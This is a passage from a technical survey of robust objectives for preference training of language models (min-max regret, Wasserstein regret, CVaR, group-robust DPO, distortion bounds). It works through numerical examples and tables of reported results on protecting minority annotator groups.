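| Largest | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Min-max regret selects policy 2, while worst-group maximin selects policy 3. Compared with policy 2, policy 3 raises D's reward by 3 points but lowers A's by 3.5. Maximin favors policy 3 because of D's gain, while min-max regret also takes A's loss into account.

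Regret also removes the need for a common zero point. Adding 6 to all of D's rewards also raises D's best reward by 6, so every regret stays the same, but it changes which policy maximin selects. The scale of the rewards still matters. If D's rewards were twice as large, the largest regrets would be 10, 6 and 5, and min-max regret would select policy 3. Since the Bradley-Terry model infers the scale from how consistently people choose, groups with consistent members will tend to have larger regrets.

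With a smaller uncertainty set, min-max regret stays closer to the average-reward objective than worst-case reward does. If up to 10 percentage points of share can move between groups, the worst regret is 0.125 for policy 1 and 0.575 for policy 2, so min-max regret selects policy 1, whereas maximising the worst-case reward over the same set selects policy 2. Maximising the worst-case reward switches from policy 1 to policy 2 once about 6 points can move, while min-max regret does not switch until about 45 points can.

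Agarwal and Zhang (2022) proposed the criterion in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* to stop noisy populations from dominating training. In their example, one number must estimate the values in two populations. Every value in the first is 0.1, and the values in the second are 0 or 1 with equal chance. The candidates are 0.3 and 0.6, with squared error as the loss. The second population has an expected loss of at least 0.25 whatever the estimate, so it determines the worst-case loss, which is slightly lower for 0.6 (0.26) than for 0.3 (0.29). But regret, the excess over the better candidate's loss on the same population, favors 0.3. Its regret is at most 0.03 on either population, while 0.6 has a regret of 0.21 on the first. Inconsistent annotators can dominate worst-case DPO losses in the same way.

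### Wasserstein regret optimisation

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies regret to errors in the reward model. For each prompt, its uncertainty set contains the distributions over users' reward functions that lie within Wasserstein distance ρ of the learned reward r̂. In the version used for training, the distance between two reward functions is the sum of their absolute differences over all possible responses.

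A policy's average reward depends only on the mean reward users assign to each response, so this set reduces to a constraint on that mean. The mean can't move further than individual rewards move on average, and any mean within ρ of r̂ is possible because all users might share it. The opponent therefore picks a reward function s with Σ_i |s_i − r̂_i| ≤ ρ. This covers errors in the average that come from a wrong annotator mix, but it drops all information about who likes which response.

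If the policy gives response i a probability of π_i, its worst regret on the prompt is

ρ + max over i of (r̂_i − ρπ_i) − Σ_i π_i r̂_i

The opponent adds the whole budget to one response, which raises the best achievable reward by ρ but the policy's own reward by only ρπ_i. The opponent does the most damage by choosing a response with a high learned reward and a low probability. In ordinary DRO, the opponent instead lowers the reward of the most probable response, and the policy maximises Σ_i π_i r̂_i − ρ max_i π_i.

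Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and ρ is 2. Ordinary DRO gives the first two responses a 50% probability each, because any difference would increase the penalty. Min-max regret gives them 75% and 25%. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all responses correctly, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the DRO policy's. The theorem does not apply if a wrong annotator mix has changed the ranking.

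Nobody can list all possible responses to a prompt, so the training algorithm works with samples. It modifies group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely:

1. Sample a group of responses, score them with the reward model and rescale their probabilities to sum to one within the group.
2. Set the radius. It grows with the policy's KL divergence from the initial model, since the reward model is probably less reliable on unfamiliar text.
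3. Add a bonus proportional to exp((r̂_i − ρπ_i)/τ) to each score, where τ is a temperature. High-scoring responses with a low probability get the largest bonus.
4. Update the policy with GRPO on the new scores.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A small reward model supplied the training scores, and a larger one, which agreed with it on 85.7% of pairs, evaluated the results. The table shows each method's highest improvement over the initial model during training, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the improvement on the training reward at the same point.

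| Method | Evaluation reward | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, algorithm above | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, bonus for one response only, fixed radius | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ordinary DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The gain over ordinary DRO is large, and both methods had the same information about the radius. The gain of 0.16 over GRPO is less certain. The evaluation model helped set the radius and tune the other settings, and none of the methods had the usual KL penalty in its loss, so ordinary RLHF lacked its standard protection against errors in the reward model. The simpler regret method did worse than GRPO. The experiment did not test a change in the annotator mix, since it used one reward model to represent all users.

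### MinMax Regret Aggregation for hidden types

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses regret to protect groups of people. Its first algorithm, EM-DPO, finds the groups. Like MaxMin-RLHF, it alternates between sorting annotators into hidden preference types and refitting one model per type. However, it allows an annotator to belong partly to several types, and it trains each type's policy directly with DPO, without reward models. When training a type's policy, it weights each annotator's comparisons by the estimated probability that the annotator belongs to that type.

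Their second algorithm, MinMax Regret Aggregation, trains one policy for everyone. Let π_k be the model for type k. The regret of a shared policy π for this type is

R_k(π) = E over y from π_k of β log(π_k(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − E over y from π of β log(π_k(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

The prompt-dependent term that DPO leaves undetermined is the same in both averages, so it cancels. Maximin would need a convention to set this term, so regret fits DPO more naturally. R_k can be negative because the KL penalty keeps π_k's reward below the highest it could reach. The objective counts negative values as zero.

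Training alternates between a few batches of weighted DPO and an update that gives more weight to types with high regret. Chidambaram and colleagues tested this method on simulated users in two datasets, one based on survey answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and the other on artificial personalities. The table gives the largest regret of any type.

| Method | Survey answers | Personalities |
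|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of the types' models | 3.54 | 6.26 |
| Ordinary DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| MinMax Regret Aggregation | 1.73 | 3.44 |

The largest regret was 46% lower than with ordinary DPO on the survey data and 17% lower on the personality data. These figures use rewards from the learned models, so an error in a type's model would affect both training and evaluation. The table also has no maximin policy, so it does not show whether the two criteria would have produced noticeably different models.

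Finding the types can be impossible with only one comparison per user. If half of the users have exactly the opposite preferences of the other half, each response wins 50% of comparisons, just as it would if nobody had a preference. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, for linear rewards and under some technical conditions, asking each user to choose the best of three responses solves this problem. Many varied comparisons from the same user would also help.

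### The cost of a benchmark for every group

Unlike maximin, regret requires an estimate of the best policy for each population. If annotator types are hidden, the developer must train a separate model for each type. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) notes that a group's lowest achievable loss is "usually unknown" and estimates it in a separate first stage. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and Tu, 2023) estimates it during training and proves a bound on the resulting bias.

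For a small minority, the more serious problem is that the benchmark may be too easy. A model trained on a few comparisons will be poor, so a shared policy that serves the group badly can appear to have little regret. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, address this for medical classifiers. They train models on part of a group's data, measure the loss on the rest and subtract a margin for uncertainty. This raises the group's estimated regret, usually by more for small groups. They also show that benchmark errors matter only when they differ between groups, since a common error shifts every regret equally. Nobody seems to have tested this correction in preference training.

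Even with perfect benchmarks, regret favours groups that have more to gain. If the model writes a group's language so badly that every available policy gives the group a reward between 0 and 1, the group's regret can't exceed 1, and training will prioritise groups with larger regret. Agarwal and Zhang give a related case with three models and two populations. The second model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and the third has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. Min-max regret selects the second, because the first model's loss of 0 for the first population makes the third model's slightly higher loss there decisive. Worst-case loss selects the third model, which Agarwal and Zhang call "arguably the right choice".

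The choice can also depend on a policy that nobody would release. Suppose a fourth policy in the four-group example gives D a reward of 9 and everyone else 0. The largest regrets of the first three policies become 9, 7 and 5, and the new policy's is 10. Min-max regret now selects policy 3 instead of policy 2, although neither policy's rewards have changed. A developer can reduce this effect by comparing only with policies that would be acceptable for release. The KL penalty in EM-DPO partly serves this purpose by keeping each type's model close to the reference model.

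## How conservative the objectives are and what they cost on average

The table compares the objectives by what the opponent may change and by the reported results. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Objective | What is uncertain | Uncertainty set | Equals maximin when | Groups needed | Change in average | Change in tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Group shares | Every mix | Always | Estimated from choices | Win rate +1 to +5 points | Worse-off group's win rate +1 to +6 points |
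| Group robust DPO | Group shares | Every mix, applied to losses | Always, but for losses | Known | – | Higher worst-country accuracy |
| CVaR over users | Group shares | Shares up to p_g/α | α is at most the smallest share | Known or estimated | Lower accuracy (classifiers) | Smaller gap between groups (classifiers) |
| Risk-averse fine-tuning | The model's responses | Worst α of prompt-response pairs | Never | No | Higher scores, but worse fluency | Non-toxicity +0.27 and +0.36 |
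| DARC-ε | Raters of one response | Any weights, with a KL penalty | λ is very large (worst rater) | No | Model reward −0.07 to −0.14, human rating +0.52 | Worst 10% of prompts +0.89 |
| KLDPO and WDPO | Whole comparisons | KL or Wasserstein ball | Never | No | Agreement with human choices +1.3 to +2.5 points | – |
| DPO-PRO | Labels | χ² ball for each pair | Never | No | −2.6 to +2.8 points (clean labels) | +0.2 to +2.3 points (60% of labels flipped) |
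| Wasserstein regret | Mean reward of each response | Wasserstein ball around the learned reward | Never | No | Evaluation reward +0.16 | – |
| MinMax Regret Aggregation | Group shares | Every mix, applied to regret | All groups have the same best reward | Estimated from choices | – | Largest regret −17% and −46% |

The last two columns cannot be used to rank the methods, because the measures differ from row to row. Among the language-model experiments, only those on MaxMin-RLHF, group robust DPO and MinMax Regret Aggregation measured results for the worst-off group, and the groups in these experiments came from simulations or surveys.

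The changes in the average are also hard to interpret as losses from using a conservative objective. Several rows show a gain, which means either that the baseline stopped short of its optimum or that the evaluation used a different measure from the training.

### One shift and three sets

A single change in the population makes the sets easier to compare. Suppose the four groups make up 45%, 25%, 20% and 10% of users, instead of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%. The new mix has a total variation distance of 0.15 and a KL divergence of 0.093 from the old one. Group D's share grows the most, by a factor of 3.33, so α must be 0.3 or lower for CVaR to cover the change.

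The first row of the table shows policy 2's actual reward under this mix and the reward that the smallest set of each kind guarantees. The other rows show the same quantities for two other changes.

| New mix (A/B/C/D, %) | Actual reward | KL guarantee | Total variation guarantee | CVaR guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45/25/20/10 | 7.10 | 7.09 | 6.78 | 6.35 |
| 50/25/12/13 | 7.11 | 7.06 | 7.11 | 6.01 |
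| 40/37.5/18/4.5 | 7.38 | 7.14 | 6.46 | 7.38 |

For the first change, the KL guarantee is almost exact because the opponent's worst mix, 47/25/17/11, happens to be close to the real one. The total variation set does not account for a group's original size, so the opponent moves all 15 points from A to D, which gives D 18% of the users. CVaR limits D to its true share of 10% but lets every other group grow by the same factor of 3.33, so the opponent raises C to 40% and B to 50% and removes A.

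How the objectives rank by conservatism depends on the shift. Total variation is exact in the second row, where ten points move from the best-served group to the worst-served. CVaR is exact in the third, where B, C and D all grow by half. A developer who expects small groups to multiply should therefore choose a different set from one who expects a general decline of the majority.

A low guarantee does not by itself reduce average reward. For the first change, all three sets select policy 2, so they give up the same average reward. KL sets select it for any radius from about 0.014 to 0.98, total variation sets select it from about 0.06 to 0.42, and CVaR has a similarly wide range. Because there are only three policies to choose from, moderate errors in the radius do not change the selected policy.

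### Choosing a radius from measured differences

If a developer can measure the user mix, the first step is to reweight the annotators to match it. The radius then needs to cover only sampling error and later changes in the population.

Standard statistics gives the first of these. If n annotators are a random sample from k groups, the KL divergence between the true and observed shares stays below c/(2n) in about 95% of samples, where c is the 95% point of a χ² distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For four groups, c is 7.81. With 40 annotators, the radius is therefore about 0.098, slightly more than the shift in the example. With 400, it is 0.0098, which is too small to move the choice away from policy 1. The approximation is poor for 40 annotators, because a group with a 3% share would supply at most one or two of them.

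A developer can use past changes in the population to estimate how much it might change later. For example, the rise in the share of ChatGPT users with typically feminine names is a change of 0.15 in total variation distance. The total variation distance across two successive changes is at most the sum of their separate distances, so a developer can add an allowance for sampling error to an allowance for drift. This bound does not hold for KL divergence.

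*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) allows separate radii for shifts in group shares, prompts and labels. The group set is a total variation ball, as in the example. With separate radii, a developer can base each one on its own measurement but has more settings to tune. When Jian and Yang varied the label radius on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score on an instruction-following benchmark rose from 77.6 at a radius of zero to 79.6 at 0.005, then fell to 77.5 at 0.01. Tuning on such benchmarks would select the radius with the highest score, which may not be the one that covers the change in users.

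### The price in average reward

If the annotator mix is correct, policy 2's average reward is 0.225 points lower than policy 1's, and policy 3's is 2.98 points lower. Under the 45/25/20/10 mix, policy 2 beats policy 1 by 0.30 points, while policy 3 still trails policy 1 by 1.80. Policy 3 would beat policy 2 only if D grew to more than 45% of users, with the increase coming from A's share. For a developer who is merely unsure of the shares, maximin therefore gives up a lot of average reward to protect against a change that will hardly ever happen.

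The loss in average performance is not as stable in real models. Jian and Yang compared several robust versions of DPO on a dataset of emotional texts, with preferences generated by reward functions. The table lists each version's average accuracy in predicting these preferences, followed by its accuracy for the worst of six groups. The version that uses only group weights is a form of group robust DPO.

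| Method | Qwen-0.5B, no shift | Qwen-0.5B, group shift | Llama-1B, no shift | Llama-1B, group shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 / 77.8 | 81.8 / 76.2 | 88.8 / 86.2 | 88.2 / 83.4 |
| WDPO | 84.9 / 84.1 | 82.7 / 78.9 | 87.5 / 84.2 | 87.2 / 80.9 |
| Group weights only | 84.9 / 77.3 | 83.0 / 76.8 | 89.0 / 87.0 | 88.6 / 83.4 |

On Qwen without a shift, WDPO lowered average accuracy by 2.0 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points. On Llama, it lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points and worst-group accuracy by 2.0 points. Group weighting lowered both measures on Qwen and raised both on Llama. The full method, with all three radii, did better on Qwen, where it matched DPO's average and raised worst-group accuracy to 85.1. These groups are clusters of similar texts, so even this result is weak evidence about groups of people.

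In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) trained models to reproduce the survey answers of different countries and of different demographic groups in the United States. They compared three ways to combine the groups' rewards: the average, the minimum, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups with low past rewards. Using the minimum usually lowered the average score. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked answers to questions put to Americans, the minimum gave an average score of 0.434 and a worst-group score of 0.294, while the adaptive rule gave 0.499 and 0.285. Compared with the adaptive rule, the minimum raised the worst-group score by 0.009 and lowered the average by 0.065.

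There were two exceptions, both with the small model Qwen3-0.6B. On one task, its average score was higher with the minimum than with the adaptive rule (0.823 against 0.780). On the cross-national data, training it on the average gave markedly lower average and worst-group scores than the adaptive rule. If training were complete, no other objective could give a higher average score than the average itself, so part of the difference must come from how well each reward signal suits the optimiser.

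Older work on fair classification gives another reason to compare robust objectives with strong baselines. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) tested 17 types of model on eight tabular datasets, with more than 340,000 configurations. Tree-based models trained on average loss matched or beat the worst-group accuracy of neural networks trained with CVaR, χ² or worst-group objectives. The robust models' performance also depended heavily on the measure, and one that did well on CVaR could have poor worst-group accuracy. Trees have no direct counterpart in language-model training, but a better base model may similarly help more than a robust objective.

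### Few people in the tail

A developer has to estimate the cost from a sample of annotators, and tail measures need larger samples than averages do. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive the sampling error of an estimated CVaR. Their cases are prompts, but the formula works for people too. With n users and a threshold t at the edge of the worst-off fraction α, the standard error is approximately

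SD(min(u, t)) / (α√n)

where SD is the standard deviation over users. Lowering α reduces the numerator, since fewer rewards lie below the threshold, but it reduces the denominator faster.

With 40 annotators, the standard error for policy 2 is 0.21 for the average reward, 0.54 for CVaR at α = 0.3 and 1.08 for CVaR at α = 0.1. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 43 annotators for the average, 290 for α = 0.3 and 1,160 for α = 0.1. These figures assume that the developer knows each annotator's reward exactly, so real samples would have to be larger. The error is also lopsided. In samples with nobody from group D, the estimate of policy 2's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 6, while the true value is 4.8.

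Forty annotators, a pool as small as InstructGPT's, are too few even to establish that policy 2 has a lower average reward than policy 1. The difference of 0.225 has a standard error of 0.25, and the developer would need about 200 annotators for the difference to be twice its standard error.

The bound that Jian and Yang prove for their training method shrinks as slowly as the one for KLDPO and WDPO. It depends on the number of comparisons from the smallest group, so collecting more data from the largest groups doesn't tighten it.

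### Careless annotators and small minorities

An annotator who clicks at random can look like a member of a neglected minority, since the policy predicts the choices of both badly. *DORO* (2021) addresses this by setting aside the fraction ε of the data with the highest losses at each step as likely outliers and applying CVaR to the rest. The developer has to choose ε because the true amount of noise is unknown.

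In the four-group example, setting ε = 0.03 would remove exactly group D. At α = 0.3, the trimmed CVaR of policy 2 is 6.88, and it would stay there even if D's reward fell from 2 to −100. The same setting would be right if those 3% were careless clickers, but the losses don't show whether they are.

Trimming can also keep the wrong data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) gives the example of estimating a mean from a starting guess near the outliers. The outliers then have the smallest losses, so the algorithm keeps them, drops much of the good data and moves its estimate closer to the outliers at the next step. The paper therefore calls the procedure a heuristic. In preference training, if the model already fits the majority, trimming would tend to discard the minority's data because its losses are larger.

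Some protection against extreme values is still necessary. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) finds that even a smoother objective, which does not optimise a worst case directly, tends to overweight outliers, so the paper adds similar trimming. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) cites the result that the mean of the outcomes between two quantiles is insensitive to small changes in the distribution if and only if it leaves out both extremes. Ordinary CVaR includes the worst outcomes, so a single annotator with a very low estimated reward can change it a great deal.

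Asking the same annotator again is a better way to tell carelessness from disagreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many annotations do not express a preference, because people also answer questions on which they have no opinion. When the researchers removed the least self-consistent annotators from two preference datasets, the majority's judgement of harm reversed on 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

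Developers can repeat questions to detect random clicking without assuming which preferences are normal. An annotator who chooses at random gives the same answer to a repeated pair half of the time. A consistent annotator who picks their preferred response 90% of the time gives the same answer 82% of the time, whether their preference is common or rare. If the developer repeats 20 pairs and requires 14 matching answers, about 6% of random clickers pass and about 5% of these consistent annotators fail.

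Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency was skewed in one direction instead of cancelling out. If inconsistent annotators are more common in some groups than in others, filtering them out also changes the annotator mix. A developer should therefore filter before working out the group shares and the radius.

### Rewards that cannot be compared

So far, we have measured losses in average reward as if a point of reward meant the same for everyone. Maximin and CVaR depend on where zero is set on each group's reward scale. The average-reward objective doesn't, but it does depend on the size of each group's unit, and so does the loss in average reward from using any other objective.

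In the four-group example, moving from policy 1 to policy 2 lowers group A's reward by 1.5 points, which reduces the average by 0.9, while the other groups' gains raise it by 0.675. If a unit of A's reward were worth less than three-quarters of a unit of everyone else's, policy 2 would have the higher average. Comparison data can't show whether this is so, because a reward difference of 1.5 means only that A's members pick the better response 82% of the time, and they might do so because they care a lot or because they read carefully. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that rewards in RLHF capture only the order of preferences.

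One remedy is to rescale each group's rewards so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. After rescaling, the three policies have average rewards of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.09, and minimum rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0. Policy 2 is best on both measures, so the trade-off between the average and the worst group disappears. However, rescaling gives a slight preference in one group the same range of rewards as a strong preference in another.

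In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) make the weaker assumption that every user's utility lies between 0 and 1 on a common scale. Annotators could also be asked for ratings instead of comparisons, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people may understand the criterion differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the question would not reveal this difference, since each could answer consistently.

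### The case for averaging

A developer who can assign probabilities to the possible user mixes does not need a worst-case objective. Reward is linear in the group shares, so averaging over the possible mixes gives the average-reward objective at the expected mix. In the example, if the user mix either matches the annotator mix or shifts to 45/25/20/10, policy 2 has a higher expected reward than policy 1 when the probability of a shift is above 43%. A robust objective selects policy 2 even if the developer thinks the shift is much less likely, as long as the uncertainty set includes the new mix.

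Standard training does not always favour what the majority likes most. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that ranking responses by their average chance of winning tends to favour compromises over polarising answers. This helps a minority with strong objections, but it can also produce bland responses. They add that many developers reduce the annotations for each pair to a majority vote before training, so no objective, robust or not, can use the minority's choices.

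Even if the annotators represent the users perfectly, the lack of information about intensity limits how well any method can do on average. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the trained policy. In their model, a user with utilities u(a) and u(b) chooses a with probability σ(κ(u(a) − u(b))). (They write β for κ, the consistency of choices.) The equilibrium policy of Nash learning from human feedback has a distortion of at most

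(κ/2) / (2σ(κ) − 1)

The proof has three steps:

1. Define the margin of a over b as the probability that a user chooses a minus the probability that the user chooses b. As a function of the utility difference, it is an S-shaped curve with slope κ/2 at zero, and it reaches 2σ(κ) − 1 when the difference is 1.
2. Because of this shape, the margin is at most (κ/2)·u(a) − (2σ(κ) − 1)·u(b) for every user.
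3. Let a come from the trained policy and b from the best one, with average utilities W and W*. The trained policy's average margin is at least zero because no policy beats it at equilibrium. Therefore (κ/2)·W ≥ (2σ(κ) − 1)·W*, and rearranging gives the bound.

The bound is 1.31 at κ = 2 and 2.53 at κ = 5. At κ = 2, a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 88% of cases. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a lower distortion. Ordinary RLHF can do much worse in this model, and with a KL penalty its distortion grows exponentially in κ.

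A later paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026), traces most of this weakness to the training data. It studies RLHF with limits on the size of the rewards and shows that in a representative case the distortion is of order κB, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the log ratio between a response's probability in the preference data and its probability under the reference policy. If the developer collects comparisons on the reference model's own responses, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. According to the paper's lay summary, diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF break down.

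This is a good argument for comparing a model's own responses, but it does not resolve the concern about the annotator mix, because B measures a mismatch between responses rather than between people. The guarantee also concerns the average over all users, so it can hold even when one group does badly, if others gain enough.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (October 2026), Brodkey, Tamez and Roth used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to simulate one comparison per person, then trained a policy to choose which coffee to serve. They evaluated the policy on six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Compared with choosing a coffee at random, Nash learning raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. The worst group's distortion was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 under random choice.

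Their own method lets the choice depend on the user's groups and reduced the figure to 1.08. They prove the bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, including overlapping groups. In a second study, in which a language model playing different personas rated six written answers, the method's worst-group distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning.

Giving different groups different policies removes much of the conflict that robust objectives are meant to manage. If each of the four groups received its favourite among the three policies, the average reward would be 8.75 under the annotator mix and 8.08 under the 45/25/20/10 mix, both higher than any single policy achieves. A wrong estimate of the group shares would not matter, since no group's policy would depend on them.

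But the system must know each user's groups, and a group's members must want similar things. Brodkey and colleagues prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 when its members share a favourite response, but Ali and colleagues found low agreement within demographic groups. Small groups also need a lot of data, because the error bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group. With four responses to one prompt and six groups, it would take about 6.5 million comparisons to guarantee with 95% confidence that no alternative beats the policy by more than 10 percentage points within a group that makes up 3% of the population. The bound is very cautious, since the coffee study did well with about 3,000 people, though its groups were probably much larger than 3%.
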